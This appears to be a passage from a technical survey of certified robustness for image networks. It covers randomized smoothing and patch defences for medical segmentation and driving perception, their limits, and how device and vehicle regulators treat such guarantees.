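Many medical networks perform segmentation, labeling every pixel to outline an organ or lesion instead of naming a disease. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) adapted smoothing to this task in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*.

Treating the whole outline as one label doesn't work, because a single changed pixel makes a different outline and no outline wins a majority. Certifying each pixel separately creates a statistical problem. A 512 × 512 image has 262,144 pixels, so an error probability of 0.1% per pixel could give about 262 false certificates in one image. Their method, SegCertify, works as follows:

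1. As for a classifier, choose each pixel's label from a few noisy copies and count its votes on new ones.
2. For each pixel, compute the probability of getting so many votes if the label's true share were only τ, for example 75%. This is the p-value.
3. Compare the p-values with a limit that allows for the number of pixels, and abstain wherever the p-value is too large.

All certified pixels then have the same radius,

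R = σΦ⁻¹(τ),

which is 0.67σ for τ = 75%.

The Bonferroni correction in step 3 divides the permitted error by the number of pixels. With 100 noisy copies and a permitted error of 0.1%, a single pixel would need 89 votes. With 262,144 pixels, the permitted error per pixel falls to 0.001/262,144 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹, and each pixel needs 97 votes.

The Holm correction is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and divides the permitted error by the number of pixels still to be tested. Once about 78% of the pixels have passed, 96 votes are enough, and the last 3% need only 95. The error probability for the whole image remains 0.1%.

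A higher threshold gives a larger radius but needs more copies. At τ = 95%, even 100 votes out of 100 would not prove that a label's true share exceeds the threshold, because a label with a true share of exactly 95% receives all 100 votes 0.6% of the time. Fischer and colleagues used 500 copies for that threshold.

They state that the output at certified pixels stays the same under any perturbation up to R, but their proof shows only that the same label stays in the lead. An attacker can reduce a vote share of just over 75% to just over 50%. The label still leads, but its share is below the 75% threshold, so the system abstains. Only pixels with a share above 91% are safe from this. An attacker may therefore be able to erase part of an outline without changing any label.

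### Certified outlines of lungs, hearts and clavicles

*Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to chest X-rays, skin photographs and colonoscopy images. It used a diffusion model to remove the noise before passing each image to an ordinary segmentation network. The diffusion model, trained on everyday photographs, worked on medical images without further training.

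They measured quality by the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the network's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of the two outlines' areas. A perfect outline scores 1. The table gives their results on one set of chest X-rays with ResUNet++, the most robust of three networks.

| ℓ2 radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles | Abstentions (% of pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no certificate | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0 |
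| 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 5 |
| 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 8 |
| 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 12 |

Networks can still outline large organs in noisy images, but not narrow bones such as the clavicle. Many lesions are closer in size to a clavicle than to a lung. The score for outlining polyps in colonoscopy images was 0.45 at a radius of 0.34. For skin lesions, which usually fill much of the photograph, the score was still 0.77 at a radius of 0.67.

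The choice of network also matters. On lungs from another hospital collection, ResUNet++ scored 0.90 at a radius of 0.67, but DeepLabV2 scored 0.04.

The certified scores exclude abstained pixels, which inflates them. Suppose an organ covers 10,000 pixels, and the network labels 8,000 correctly and abstains on the other 2,000. The Dice score is 1 if the abstained pixels are excluded, but 0.89 if they are counted as missed. Abstentions also tend to occur along boundaries, where surgeons and radiotherapy planners need precision.

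### Faster certificates

Randomized smoothing needs many runs of the network per image, which is too slow for use during a colonoscopy. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a Lipschitz-bounded network, which needs only one run. If the leading label at a pixel is ahead by m, and L is the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, changing that pixel's label takes a perturbation of size at least m/(√2 L), the same radius as for a classifier.

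Their method also uses the fact that one perturbation has to pay for all the pixels it changes. If pixel i has radius Rᵢ, an attacker with budget ε can change a group of pixels only if

R₁² + R₂² + … ≤ ε².

To find the largest possible group, the program sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squared radii, smallest first, for as long as the total stays within the squared budget. Suppose 100 pixels each have a radius of 0.05. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 could change any one of them, but no more than (0.1/0.05)² = 4 at once.

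On street scenes, this method took about 0.1 seconds per image, compared with about 60 seconds for smoothing, and certified accuracy was similar at small radii. On colonoscopy images, one run took about 0.05 seconds, but the guarantee was weak. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the network was certified to miss at most 61% of polyp pixels, and this limit rose to 77% at 0.2 and 87% at 0.3. These limits include pixels that the network misses without any attack. They may also be higher than any attack could reach, because the method assumes that any sufficiently small change in the network's output is possible.

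*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) offers a probabilistic guarantee instead of a worst-case one. The method draws 8,000 random perturbations from the permitted set, runs the network on each, and computes ranges that are likely to contain the network's outputs under a new random perturbation. With 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of random perturbations leave every certified pixel's label unchanged. This guarantee applies to the network itself, not to a smoothed version of it. Certification took 5.6 minutes on average for a lung-imaging network with 15 million parameters, and 9.8 minutes for a network that segments retinal scans.

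On street scenes, the method left only 0.06% of pixels uncertified at a radius of 0.17, where SegCertify left 7%. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the two guarantees differ. The difference is large because a random perturbation of length r in a 512 × 512 image typically moves the image by only about r/512 in any particular direction, including the one an attacker would choose. The result therefore provides almost no assurance against attackers. It could still be useful to a hospital concerned about scanner noise, if the random perturbations resemble that noise.

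Other medical defences come with no guarantee. In *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) set the diagonal Haar details of CT and ultrasound images to zero and report better segmentation under attack. But their network adds features from the unfiltered image to those from the filtered one, so changes to the diagonal details still reach the network, and the filter doesn't protect it as a full projection would.

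### CalCErt and confidence scores

Doctors may act on a network's confidence as well as its label. A network is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to limit how far an attacker can disturb this. They sort predictions into bins by confidence and, for each bin, use the bound

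error under attack ≤ measured error + √( ln 40 / 2m ) + L·R.

The error is the gap between average confidence and accuracy, m is the number of images in the bin, L is the maximum rate at which confidence changes with the image, and R is the ℓ2 budget, here 0.1.

Suppose the measured error is 0.05, the bin contains 100 images and L is 2. The bound is then

0.05 + 0.136 + 0.2 ≈ 0.39,

so predictions made with 90% confidence might be right only 51% of the time. The published bounds are about this loose. For vision transformers, they typically differed from the measured error by 0.3 to 0.5.

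Fillioux and colleagues tested the bounds on 11 medical image tasks with random noise and four attacks. For vision transformers, the bounds held in 90% to 99% of bins when test and calibration images came from the same source. The bounds failed much more often on three organ datasets where the sources differed. On those datasets, they held in only 23% to 57% of bins for ResNet-18, a smaller network.

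CalCErt estimates L from the slope of the confidence at the image, but the slope may be much steeper a short distance away, so the method doesn't give a certificate in the strict sense. Fillioux and colleagues call the estimate a first-order approximation and present the work as exploratory.

The formula also doesn't account for correct predictions that an attack makes wrong. With a valid L, this would be harmless in bins above 50% confidence, because the predicted label can't change unless its confidence falls to 50% or less. In lower bins, which occur only in tasks with three or more classes, an attacker could change the label while the confidence stays in the same bin.

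### Certified budgets and real scans

Scanner noise is much larger than any certified radius. In a soft-tissue window, noise of 10 Hounsfield units is 0.025 of the range. Over a 512 × 512 slice, that noise has an ℓ2 norm of 12.8, so two scans of the same motionless patient would differ by about 18. The largest radius Laousy and colleagues certified is 0.67.

A second scan is still unlikely to change the outline much. The noise is spread over all directions and moves the image only about 0.035 in any given one, which makes an ℓ2 certificate a poor way to describe random noise. Smoothing also deliberately adds at least ten times as much noise.

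Differences between scanners are harder to certify against because they can shift all pixels in the same direction. If one scanner reads 5 units higher than another, the ℓ2 distance is 6.4, almost ten times the certified radius. A certificate for brightness shifts would suit this case far better. Li and colleagues used smoothing to certify many ordinary photographs for shifts of 40% of the range, which would be 160 units here. But scanners also differ in sharpness, slice thickness and reconstruction software, and no simple formula covers all of these.

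A radius of 0.67 can also be too large. Take a faint lung nodule 5 mm across that is 150 units denser than the tissue around it. With pixels 0.7 mm wide, it covers about 40 of them in one slice, and in a lung window it changes each by 0.1. Its ℓ2 length is

0.1 × √40 ≈ 0.63.

If a network labels these pixels "healthy" without the nodule, and that label is certified within a radius of 0.67, the network must also label them healthy with the nodule. A doctor would want this from a network that outlines the lungs, but a nodule detector with the same certificate would be guaranteed to miss the nodule.

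Pixel counts also obscure the errors that matter most to patients. Suppose a colonoscopy image shows one polyp of 9,500 pixels and another of 500. An attack that removes 5% of the polyp pixels could trim only the edge of the large polyp or delete the small one. A certified limit of 5% allows either outcome. Developers could certify that at least some pixels of each polyp survive, which is closer to what a doctor needs to know, although a few surviving pixels may not be enough for the doctor to notice the polyp.

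The datasets are also small. The chest X-ray set used for the table has 247 images, and Laousy and colleagues tested on a fifth of them, or about 49. With that few images, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 17 points, so a measured Dice score of 0.90 gives a lower bound of only about 0.73 for new patients from the same source. That bound is probably too pessimistic, since lung scores vary little between patients, but it doesn't apply to patients at another hospital.

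### What device regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may go on sale. Since 2023, the law has required makers of devices with software that can connect to the internet to submit a list of software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. They must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends a threat model for the whole system around the device, which would include networks like the one Mirsky and colleagues broke into.

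A January 2025 draft FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning, performance drift and model evasion, in which someone crafts inputs to deceive a model, among the threats that makers should consider. It does not call for a mathematical proof of robustness.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires software to perform reliably and repeatably. Makers must follow the state of the art in development, including information security, and specify the IT security measures that a device needs, such as protection against unauthorised access. The regulation does not mention adversarial examples, but Article 15 of the AI Act does. Under the version of the Act adopted in 2024, AI devices that need approval from an outside body count as high-risk, so the article would apply to them from August 2028.

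Laousy and colleagues noted in 2023 that certified defences for medical segmentation were lacking, even though regulators were already approving segmentation models. No cleared device is publicly known to rely on a robustness certificate, but one could exist, because public approval summaries often include little detail about how a maker tested robustness. A regulator would probably learn more from tests on scanners at several hospitals than from a certificate at the radii certified so far.

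## Driving

A traffic sign affects a car's brakes only after its image has passed through a camera and several programs. Suppose a stop sign has a 10 cm wide sticker on it and the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. The sticker is 2,000 × 0.1 / 40 = 5 pixels wide in the image at a distance of 40 m, and 10 pixels wide at 20 m.

| Stage | What happens to the sticker's effect |
|---|---|
| Scene | sun, shade and viewing angle change its appearance |
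| Lens | blur softens its edges, and rain or dirt may hide part of it |
| Sensor | noise changes its pixel values, and very bright areas saturate |
| Image processing | exposure control, compression and resizing can change every pixel |
| Detector or classifier | the network outputs a box and a label |
| Tracker | software links boxes from successive frames into one object |
| Planner | software chooses a path and a speed |
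| Controls | steering and brakes move the car, which changes the next image |

A pixel certificate applies only to the detector or classifier, not to what the tracker, planner and controls do with its output. It covers a disturbance in the scene, lens or sensor only if the resulting change in the network's input lies within the perturbation set. A sign classifier usually receives a small image that a detector has cropped from the frame. If a sticker makes the detector shift the crop by one pixel, nearly every value in that image can change.

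### Physical attacks

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists attacks on sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane marking, trajectory prediction and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Most attackers on the road can change only the physical scene, not the image's pixel values. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes patches, which cover a fixed area, from adversarial textures, which cover a whole surface, such as all of a person's clothes.

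An attacker can also project a pattern onto a sign without touching it. A projector can only add light, so this works better at night than in sunshine. Other attacks interfere with the camera itself. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates two of these. One uses sound to disturb the image stabiliser, causing motion blur, and the other uses an extra lens to magnify or shrink part of the picture.

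Patches are far too large for the usual norm budgets. A 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 colour photograph changes up to 3,072 values. If it turns black pixels white, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of √3072 ≈ 55.4. Smoothing can't certify a radius anywhere near that. But the patch covers only about 2% of the pixels, so a defender can hide parts of the image and check whether the rest still gets the same label.

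### Certified patch defences

PatchCleanser does this with any classifier. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied it to GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. In their threat model, the attacker can fill one 5 × 5 square of a 32 × 32 image with anything. The defence uses 36 masks, each 9 × 9 pixels, in a grid with a spacing of five pixels. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely. The program works as follows:

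1. Classify the image once with each mask. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority label and combine it with every mask in the set. If the label never changes, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

A clean image gets a certificate if it gets the right label under every combination of one or two masks, 666 in all. To see why this is enough, let M be a mask that hides the patch. With M applied, the attacked and clean images are identical, so the attacked image gets the right label and keeps it under any second mask. If all 36 one-mask labels agree, they are therefore right. If they disagree, a wrong minority label can't pass the second-mask test, because adding M removes the patch and restores the right label. So if the majority label is right, it is the output. If the majority label is wrong, the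 right label is in the minority and M passes the test, so the output is still right.

The table shows the results on 2,000 test images. The ResNet-50 images were larger, but the patch again covered 2.4% of each image.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy with defence (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy with defence under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8 | 1.7 | 72.8 |
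| Small network, with masks | 93.2 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1 | 4.8 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 93.7 | 60.0 | 85.7 |

Ordinary training fails because one mask can hide the symbol in the middle of a sign. The small network's error rate was about 3% with masks at the border, but 50% to 59% with the four central masks. None of the 651 speed-limit signs got a certificate, since 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the networks on images with random pairs of masks, choosing central masks more often.

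For the retrained ResNet-50, the true robust accuracy lies between 60.0% and 85.7%. The upper figure is probably too high, because the attack targeted the network without its defence. The paper doesn't report how many speed-limit signs the retrained network certifies. Other signs make up 67% of the test images, so the 60.0% could in principle include no speed-limit signs. The permitted patch is also small. On a 60 cm wide sign that fills the image, it is a square just over 9 cm wide.

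An older approach uses a network that classifies small windows of the image separately, with each window casting one vote for a label. Suppose the windows are 17 pixels wide and start every 8 pixels on a 224 × 224 image. There are 26 × 26 = 676 windows, and a 32 × 32 patch touches at most 6 × 6 = 36 of them. The patch can switch each of those votes from the leading label to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two, so a lead of more than 72 votes is safe. The drawback is that no window shows the whole object.

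Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, compare the two approaches on ImageNet. PatchGuard is a defence of the small-window type.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 84 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| PatchGuard | 54–55 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 19.7 |

CertMask uses only one round of masks and has a reported certified accuracy of 75.5% for a 2% patch, but its decision rule looks unsound. Exactly k masks hide each possible patch, and when the masked copies get different labels, the rule returns a label that appears exactly k times. An attacker could let one more copy keep the right label, so that it appears k + 1 times. The rule would then return the majority label, which may be wrong.

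Certified accuracy falls as patches grow, because the masks have to grow too. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was almost zero for a patch 130 pixels wide, about a third of the image. The proof for a single patch also doesn't apply to two separate stickers, because one mask may hide only one of them.

A car may receive images that already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that double masking cannot certify such an image if its clean version had a certificate and the patch changed the network's label. One of the masks hides the patch and restores the original label, so the labels disagree. The defence still returns the right label, but without a certificate.

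MRCert solves this by testing combinations of up to four masks, assuming that each input is either clean or has one patch. Its certified accuracy on attacked ImageNet images is 35.1% for patches 16 pixels wide, which cover 0.5% of the image. The number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 66,711 for a set of 36 masks.

None of this helps against a texture that covers the whole object, because hiding the texture also hides the object. Zhang and colleagues propose a defence but don't prove its robustness. It computes Haar wavelet details at several scales, blurs regions where these details are unusually large, and passes the image to an adversarially trained detector. Against attacks designed for this defence, its average precision, a measure of detection quality, was over 21 points higher than that of earlier methods.

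### Certified object detection

A driving system has to find objects before it can classify them, and an attacker may want to hide one. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes ObjectSeeker as a defense that runs an ordinary detector on many masked copies of the image and does not need to know the patch's size, shape or position. An object gets a certificate if, for every patch position in the threat model, the detector still finds the object in a copy where a mask hides the patch. The system then keeps that detection however the patch affects the other copies.

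ObjectSeeker certified 10 to 40 percentage points more objects than earlier methods, two to six times as many, and lost about 1% of performance on clean images. It guarantees only that a patch won't make certified objects disappear. A patch could still make the detector report an object that isn't there, and the car might brake for it.

Attackers may also use much larger patches than the defences can handle. The vehicle-hiding patch in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) covers 25% of the vehicle's bounding box, or about 1.7 square metres on the side of a car 4.5 m long and 1.5 m high. If the car takes up 8% of the frame, the patch covers 2% of the frame. Researchers have certified many classifier predictions against patches of that size, but a mask that covers this patch also hides at least a quarter of the car.

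### Ten frames a second

A randomized smoothing certificate usually has an error probability of up to 0.1%, the usual maximum for a public leaderboard according to Mangal and colleagues. A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so the expected number of unsound certificates is up to 36 an hour. With 2,000 noisy copies of each frame, the computer has to run the network 20,000 times a second, or 100,000 times a second for a car with five cameras.

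The error probability is the easier problem to solve. To allow only one expected unsound certificate in 10,000 hours, it has to fall to about 3 in a billion. If all the noisy copies agree, the number needed for a given radius grows with the logarithm of the permitted odds:

ln(360,000,000) / ln(1,000) ≈ 19.7 / 6.9 ≈ 2.9.

About 5,700 copies would then give the same radius as 2,000 did before. Speed remains a problem because one camera would need 57,000 runs a second. PatchCleanser has no sampling error, but it may need 6,660 runs a second for each sign in view. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs only one run per frame.

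A tracker can correct isolated errors. It may wait for several detections before reporting a new object, and keep an object for several frames after the detector loses it. If a detector missed a car in 5% of frames, independently each time, the chance of missing it in five given frames in a row would be about one in three million. But a sticker on a sign or dirt on a lens stays there from frame to frame, so the errors occur in consecutive frames, and the tracker may keep a wrong label just as it would a right one.

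Certificates for single frames guarantee the behaviour of the car over a whole drive only under narrow conditions. If the planner used only labels, and every frame along the route had a certificate, an attack within the budget would change no label. The car would drive exactly as it would have without the attack, though that drive might itself be unsafe. If each frame independently had a 60% chance of having a certificate, ten frames in a row would all have one only 0.6% of the time. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so the figure would probably be higher, but some frames would still lack certificates. A wrong decision on one of those frames can move the car somewhere it would not otherwise have gone, and the camera then records different images.

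Steering angles and distances cause a further difficulty because they vary continuously. A certificate for them limits how much an attack can change the output, but doesn't rule out a change. Suppose a proof limits the error in the angle of the front wheels to 1°, and an attack keeps it at 1° to the left. For speed v, wheelbase L and a small angle error a in radians, the car drifts sideways by about

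v² a t² / (2L)

after t seconds. At 20 km/h with a wheelbase of 2.8 m, that is almost 0.9 m in three seconds, enough to hit a parked car. Each of the 30 frames stayed within its certified limit. A good controller would notice the drift and steer back, but the certificates for the frames don't prove that it will.

### Tests on a real car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how well errors on recorded images predict what happens on the road. They used 72 disturbances, including noise, blur, rain, glare and missing LiDAR points, none of them optimised by an attacker. They tested two separate driving systems on a Volkswagen Passat. One uses a network to compute the steering directly from camera images. The other finds obstacles in LiDAR scans and uses a planner to steer around them.

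The tests had three stages:

1. Offline, they applied each disturbance to a 128-second recording and measured how the outputs changed.
2. With hardware in the loop, they replayed recordings on the car's own computers to see which disturbances ran fast enough for live use. Two snow simulations took 22 and 36 seconds per laser scan, against a limit of 0.2 seconds.
3. On the road, they added the disturbances to live sensor data while the car drove itself at 20 km/h along a street with parked cars and no lane markings.

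With the camera system, a disturbance that causes a small average steering error could still make the car fail. The table gives the offline mean squared steering error, averaged over five disturbance strengths, and the largest single error in degrees of steering wheel rotation.

| Camera disturbance | Mean squared error | Largest error | On the road at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 217° | finished |
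| Image reduced to edges | 0.65 | 182° | finished |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | 167° | oversteered |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | 141° | oversteered |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | 168° | oversteered after 72% of the route |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 76° | collision after 96% of the route |

Averaging hides brief, sharp steering errors. All but one of the camera disturbances caused at least one error of about a sixth of a turn of the wheel or more. With histogram equalisation, which spreads out an image's brightness values, the car finished the route but had the most unsteady steering of any camera test.

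The LiDAR system showed a similar mismatch. Impulse noise left 96% of the original detections in place, yet the car failed at all three strengths. A method that thinned out the laser points left only 74%, but the car finished even at full strength. During the road tests, vehicles briefly vanished from the detections between frames. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that even a short gap can lead to a collision, and that repeated gaps keep the planner from finding a stable path.

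They also compared how offline and road tests ranked the disturbances, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between offline error and failure rate on the road was 0.56 for the camera system and 0.40 for LiDAR. For the camera system, none of the five worst disturbances offline were among the five worst on the road. Certified accuracy is also measured offline, so it may be an equally poor guide to which network drives more safely.

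The camera network retrained on disturbed images finished all 12 runs with a wet road, mud on the windscreen, low sun or raindrops, while the original network finished only one. Even if the runs were independent, this result would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22% for the retrained network. All the runs were on one street, and the network had trained on the same street in another season.

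### Camera and radar

Cars often combine cameras with radar so that one sensor can make up for errors in the other. Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested five such systems on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. They applied eight kinds of attack to the camera images and three to the radar data, one sensor at a time. The table gives detection quality as mean average precision, where 1 is perfect.

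| System | Clean | Weak motion blur | Strong motion blur | Clean, radar tests | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN, detection | 0.473 | 0.407 | 0.354 | 0.575 | 0.559 |
| RADIANT, detection | 0.363 | 0.290 | 0.272 | 0.380 | 0.370 |
| Cam&mmWave, mean depth error (m) | 2.04 | 7.16 | 10.42 | 2.04 | 2.09 |
| DORN, mean depth error (m) | 2.38 | 4.87 | 10.33 | 2.26 | 2.31 |

Camera attacks did far more damage than radar attacks. Even weak blur more than tripled Cam&mmWave's depth error, while removing most of the radar points barely changed it. Changing the radar's distance readings by 200% had a larger effect, but only reduced CRN's detection score from 0.575 to 0.530.

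The detection figures probably understate the effect of camera attacks, because the cars in nuScenes have six cameras and only images from the front one were altered. Under most of the strongest attacks, both detectors levelled off at about 75% of their clean score. That would fit a system that misses nearly everything in front of the car but still detects objects normally to the sides and rear.

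Radar helps these systems so little because their detectors commonly look for objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match one of them. If a patch hides a car from the camera, the system may discard the radar points that would have revealed it. The same filtering protects against false radar points. Zhou, Wu and colleagues recommend checking the sensors against each other and relying less on one that appears unreliable. They did not test attacks on both sensors at once, or radar attacks aimed at one particular object.

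### From perception errors to safe driving

Some proofs cover a whole drive. They assume a limit on the perception error in every frame and show that the controller can handle any error within that limit. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) cites several papers on such limits, known as perception contracts.

A simple lane-keeping example shows how this works. Let e be the car's distance from the lane centre and w the error in the camera's estimate of it, so the controller sees e + w. In each frame it corrects a fraction k of what it sees, which gives

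e' = e − k(e + w) = (1 − k)e − kw.

If w is never larger than W in either direction, then

|e'| ≤ (1 − k)|e| + kW.

A car that starts within W of the centre therefore stays within W throughout the drive. With a perception error of at most 20 cm, it never strays more than 20 cm from the centre, whatever the sequence of errors. Real cars react with a delay and can't move sideways, so proofs about them need a more detailed model.

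A pixel certificate can supply part of W. If the camera's estimate is off by up to 15 cm on clean images, and a certificate limits the change from an attack to 5 cm, then W is 20 cm. The 15 cm limit needs separate evidence, and both limits have to hold in every frame the car encounters.

*VISION-SLS* (2026) plans a path and a controller together and guarantees safety if its limit on perception error holds. In a model-car test based on laser measurements, it was safe in 100% of runs, compared with 93% reported for an earlier method. The limit comes from calibration data, so the guarantee depends on how well those data represent the conditions in use.

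Other proofs use probabilities. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) assumes a statistical model of perception errors and derives a condition for stable driving and a limit on the long-run error. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a model of perception from recorded runs. Its safety guarantee depends on the environment where those runs took place, so the method also checks whether the guarantee still holds after deployment.

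*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) reviews proofs that replace the perception network with a table of how often it confuses one state with another. For an aircraft on a taxiway, the table might give the probability that the network reports "left of centre" when the aircraft is on the centre line. If a proof assumes that errors in different frames are independent, a sticker that causes the same error in every frame violates that assumption. The paper also criticises an approach that replaces the network with a simpler function, because the approach has no formal limit on how often the network's output differs from the function's.

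Certificates may still help with such proofs. Mangal and colleagues cite work in which a more accurate perception network gave a stronger safety guarantee for the whole system. In practice, networks trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on images where they are robust. Mangal and colleagues infer that better robustness can make the system safer, but an attacker or a new environment could break the correlation between robustness and accuracy.

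### Safety standards and UN rules

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function isn't good enough for the situation. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such failures, such as low sun or an unusual sign, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard, covers deliberate attacks. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. Developers following it set safety requirements for the component, control the quality of its data, and support their safety argument with evidence. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets a minimum certified accuracy.

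On 24 June 2026, a United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It comes in two parallel versions, a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation, which AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* lists as No. 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes their aim as common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles.

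Under the proposal, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers have to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor vehicles after sale. They also have to write a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a GlobalAutoRegs session report.

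A certificate could count as evidence in a safety case, but only for a narrow claim. A manufacturer could cite Saxena and colleagues' result to argue that, for 60% of the test signs, no single square patch covering 2.4% of the image can make the defended classifier misread the sign. An assessor would still have to ask why 2.4% is the right size, whether the 60% includes stop signs and speed limits, and what the car does when it misreads a sign outside that 60%. Answering the last question requires tests or proofs of the whole vehicle.
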